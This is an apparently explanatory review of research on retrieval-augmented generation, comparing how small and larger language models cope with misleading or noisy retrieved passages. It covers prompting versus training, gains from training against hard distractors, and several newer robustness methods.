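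Prompting is a poor substitute for training in small models. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Qwen2.5-3B answered 19.5% of 200 questions correctly without retrieval and 12.0% with retrieved passages. A prompt that allowed it to ignore the passages raised the score only to 12.5%. Llama-3.1-8B also did worse with every retrieval method than without retrieval, although 200 questions give only a rough estimate.

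### Does the benefit of training shrink on harder noise?

No published study seems to have repeated Ding and colleagues' comparison of RAAT, the variance penalty and simple selection on models from 2025 or 2026. But two experiments with other methods are relevant because each trained models of different sizes against hard distractors.

Amiraz and colleagues' Hard training beat the better of their two ordinary training sets by an average of 4.9 points for the 3B reader and 1.7 for the 8B reader. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning with both rewards raised the average score with hard distractors by 8.8 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.8 for Qwen3-30B. These gains are uncertain because the starting scores don't match the paper's main results. Still, the larger model gained less from training in both comparisons, as Ding and colleagues also report.

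With hard distractors, however, the extra gain from rewarding the right source did not shrink in the larger model. Compared with rewarding the answer alone, it was 1.9 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.1 for Qwen3-30B. With random documents, the gain fell from 6.5 points for the smaller model to 1.4 for the larger one. Larger models may learn to ignore random text without special help but still benefit from feedback on misleading text, though a two-point difference without repeated runs is too small to establish this.

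Researchers also continue to report gains from new training methods. *RbFT* (2025) describes a robust fine-tuning method that significantly outperformed earlier methods when retrieval was poor. Yang, Wu and Ding found that superficial features of retrieved text are a widespread problem, and they generated training data to counter them (*Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, 2026). Yuan, Huang and colleagues report that noisy, outdated or conflicting passages often still degrade performance substantially (*Efficient Prior-Guided Reasoning for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation under Conflicts*). Their method has the model state what it already knows before it reasons about the passages. During reinforcement learning, the method randomly omits that step, which is meant to teach the model to reason as well without it.
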